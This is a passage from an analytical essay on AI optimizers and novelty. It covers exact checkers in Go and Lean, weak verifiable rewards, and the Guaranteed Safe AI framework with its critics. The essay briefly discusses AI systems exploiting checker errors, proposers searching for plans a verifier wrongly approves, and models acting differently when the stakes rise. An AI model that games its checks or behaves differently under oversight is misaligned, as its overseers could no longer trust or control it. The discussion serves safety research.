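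*Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) covers problems similar to the Dittus–Boelter example, in which a familiar formula stops working when the flow changes. Reinforcement learning brought a 9-billion-parameter model up to the level of DeepSeek V4 Flash, a leading open model, on these problems. But it rarely fixed the types of problem that the base model never solved, even with more training or a different reward. Giving the base model the right formula, collecting its solutions, and training it to produce them without the hint added about 33 percentage points.

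The regimes in those tests were new to the model, but people already knew the right formulas for them. So the tests can't show how a model would perform where nobody has any measurements.

### When an exact checker can replace the boundary

Restricting an optimizer to the region its data covers is useful because its model of the objective may be wrong outside that region. If a program can check any proposed solution exactly, the restriction adds no protection against bad solutions and can exclude good ones.

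In the board game Go, for example, the rules determine which moves are legal and who has won, however strange the moves are. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in a game where it played a move that a human would make about one time in 10,000, by its own network's estimate. A strict limit on departures from human play could have forbidden that move. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games and won 100 games to 0 against the version that had played Lee.

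The rules of Go provide a check only on the outcome of the game. During play, the program still relies on a neural network to judge positions, and an opponent can exploit the network's errors, though the only consequence is a lost game. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a program stronger than any human player.

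Mathematics can have exact checkers too. When a proof is written in Lean, a formal language for mathematics, a small program checks every step. The result doesn't depend on how unusual the proof is or how an AI system found it.

Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. In Lean's main library, for instance, dividing by zero gives zero, so a statement that doesn't exclude zero can mean something different from the usual theorem. But reading one statement and its definitions is usually far easier than checking a hundred pages of argument.

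Many "verifiable" rewards are weaker than this. A program that compares only final answers will accept a correct answer with faulty reasoning, and tests on code cover only some inputs. Rare errors matter when there are many attempts. If a checker wrongly accepts one in 10,000 wrong solutions, a model that can't solve a problem has a 56% chance of at least one apparent success in 8,192 attempts. Some of the apparent successes of base models at very large k may therefore be false, so it is important that Yue and colleagues read some of the solutions, although they read only a small sample.

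### When the check is itself a model

No program can check exactly whether a new bridge will stand, a drug will cure people or a tax will reduce poverty. Engineers can simulate the bridge, but the simulation is validated only within a limited domain. Laboratory tests can measure a drug's effect on cells, but predicting its effect on patients requires another model. A trial in one town may not show what happens when a whole country adopts a policy and people change their behavior in response.

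In these cases, a boundary is still needed, but it can apply to the checker instead of the proposal. A bridge may look unlike any earlier one while all its stresses, temperatures and materials stay within conditions that engineers have tested. A boundary around the tested physics might accept this design, even though a boundary around past bridges would reject it. Dimensionless groups worked this way for pipes.

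This works only if the engineers have chosen the right quantities. A new shape can vibrate in the wind in a way no older shape did, and a check of stresses under a steady load would miss it. For a drug or a social policy, people often don't know all the relevant quantities.

### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose to make the checking formal in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their framework has three parts:

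1. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world.
2. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
3. A *verifier* produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, showing that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

A proof of this kind can cover a plan that is unlike anything in the data. But the guarantee applies only to the world model, so it fails if the plan leads into conditions where that model is wrong. People who want such guarantees have several ways to deal with novelty.

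Developers could accept the loss of novel solutions and use the system only where the world model is well tested. But the excluded region may contain the cures and technologies that make advanced AI worth building, and developers who ignore the restriction could find them first. One argument for accepting the loss is that a missed discovery can often be made later, whereas some disasters are permanent. This argument is weaker when people die during the delay, as they do while waiting for a cure. Nobody can calculate the size of the loss from inside the tested region, either.

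Designers could let the system build new plans only from parts that people have already checked. However, parts that are safe alone can be harmful together, as some drugs are. Engineers partly deal with this by stating the conditions under which each part works. If a pump delivers at most 5 bar of pressure and a pipe can withstand 10, an engineer can approve the connection without testing that exact pair. This method covers only the interactions that someone thought to write down, so it suits pumps and software modules better than medicines.

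Another option is to widen the domain through tests, as in flight-envelope expansion. This can eventually reach new regimes, but it is slow, and some experiments are too dangerous to try. If each test can go only 10% beyond the last success, increasing a quantity a hundredfold takes 49 successful tests. An AI system might also behave well in small tests and differently when the stakes are higher. Defenders can answer that the tests need to cover only the route to one promising solution, not the entire region around it, and that a good world model could identify the most informative tests. Neither answer solves the problem if the first serious failure would be irreversible.

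Finally, they could let an unrestricted system suggest plans and use only those that a trusted checker approves. This option preserves the most novelty and is closest to what Dalrymple and colleagues have in mind. Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to models, not to the physical world. He adds that nobody has models or data good enough to prove strong claims about threats as complex as engineered pathogens. A powerful proposing system makes the problem worse, because it can search for plans that the checker wrongly approves.

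Supporters can reply that the checker can use a range of plausible models instead of a perfect one, approve a plan only if it is safe under all of them, and reject anything it can't assess. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to represent their own uncertainty for this reason. But the range has to include a model that is accurate enough for the proposed plan. Far from the data, a range wide enough to trust may lead the checker to reject nearly everything, while a narrower range could lead it to approve an unsafe plan, for the same reason that the farmer's line led to a recommended dose of 5.
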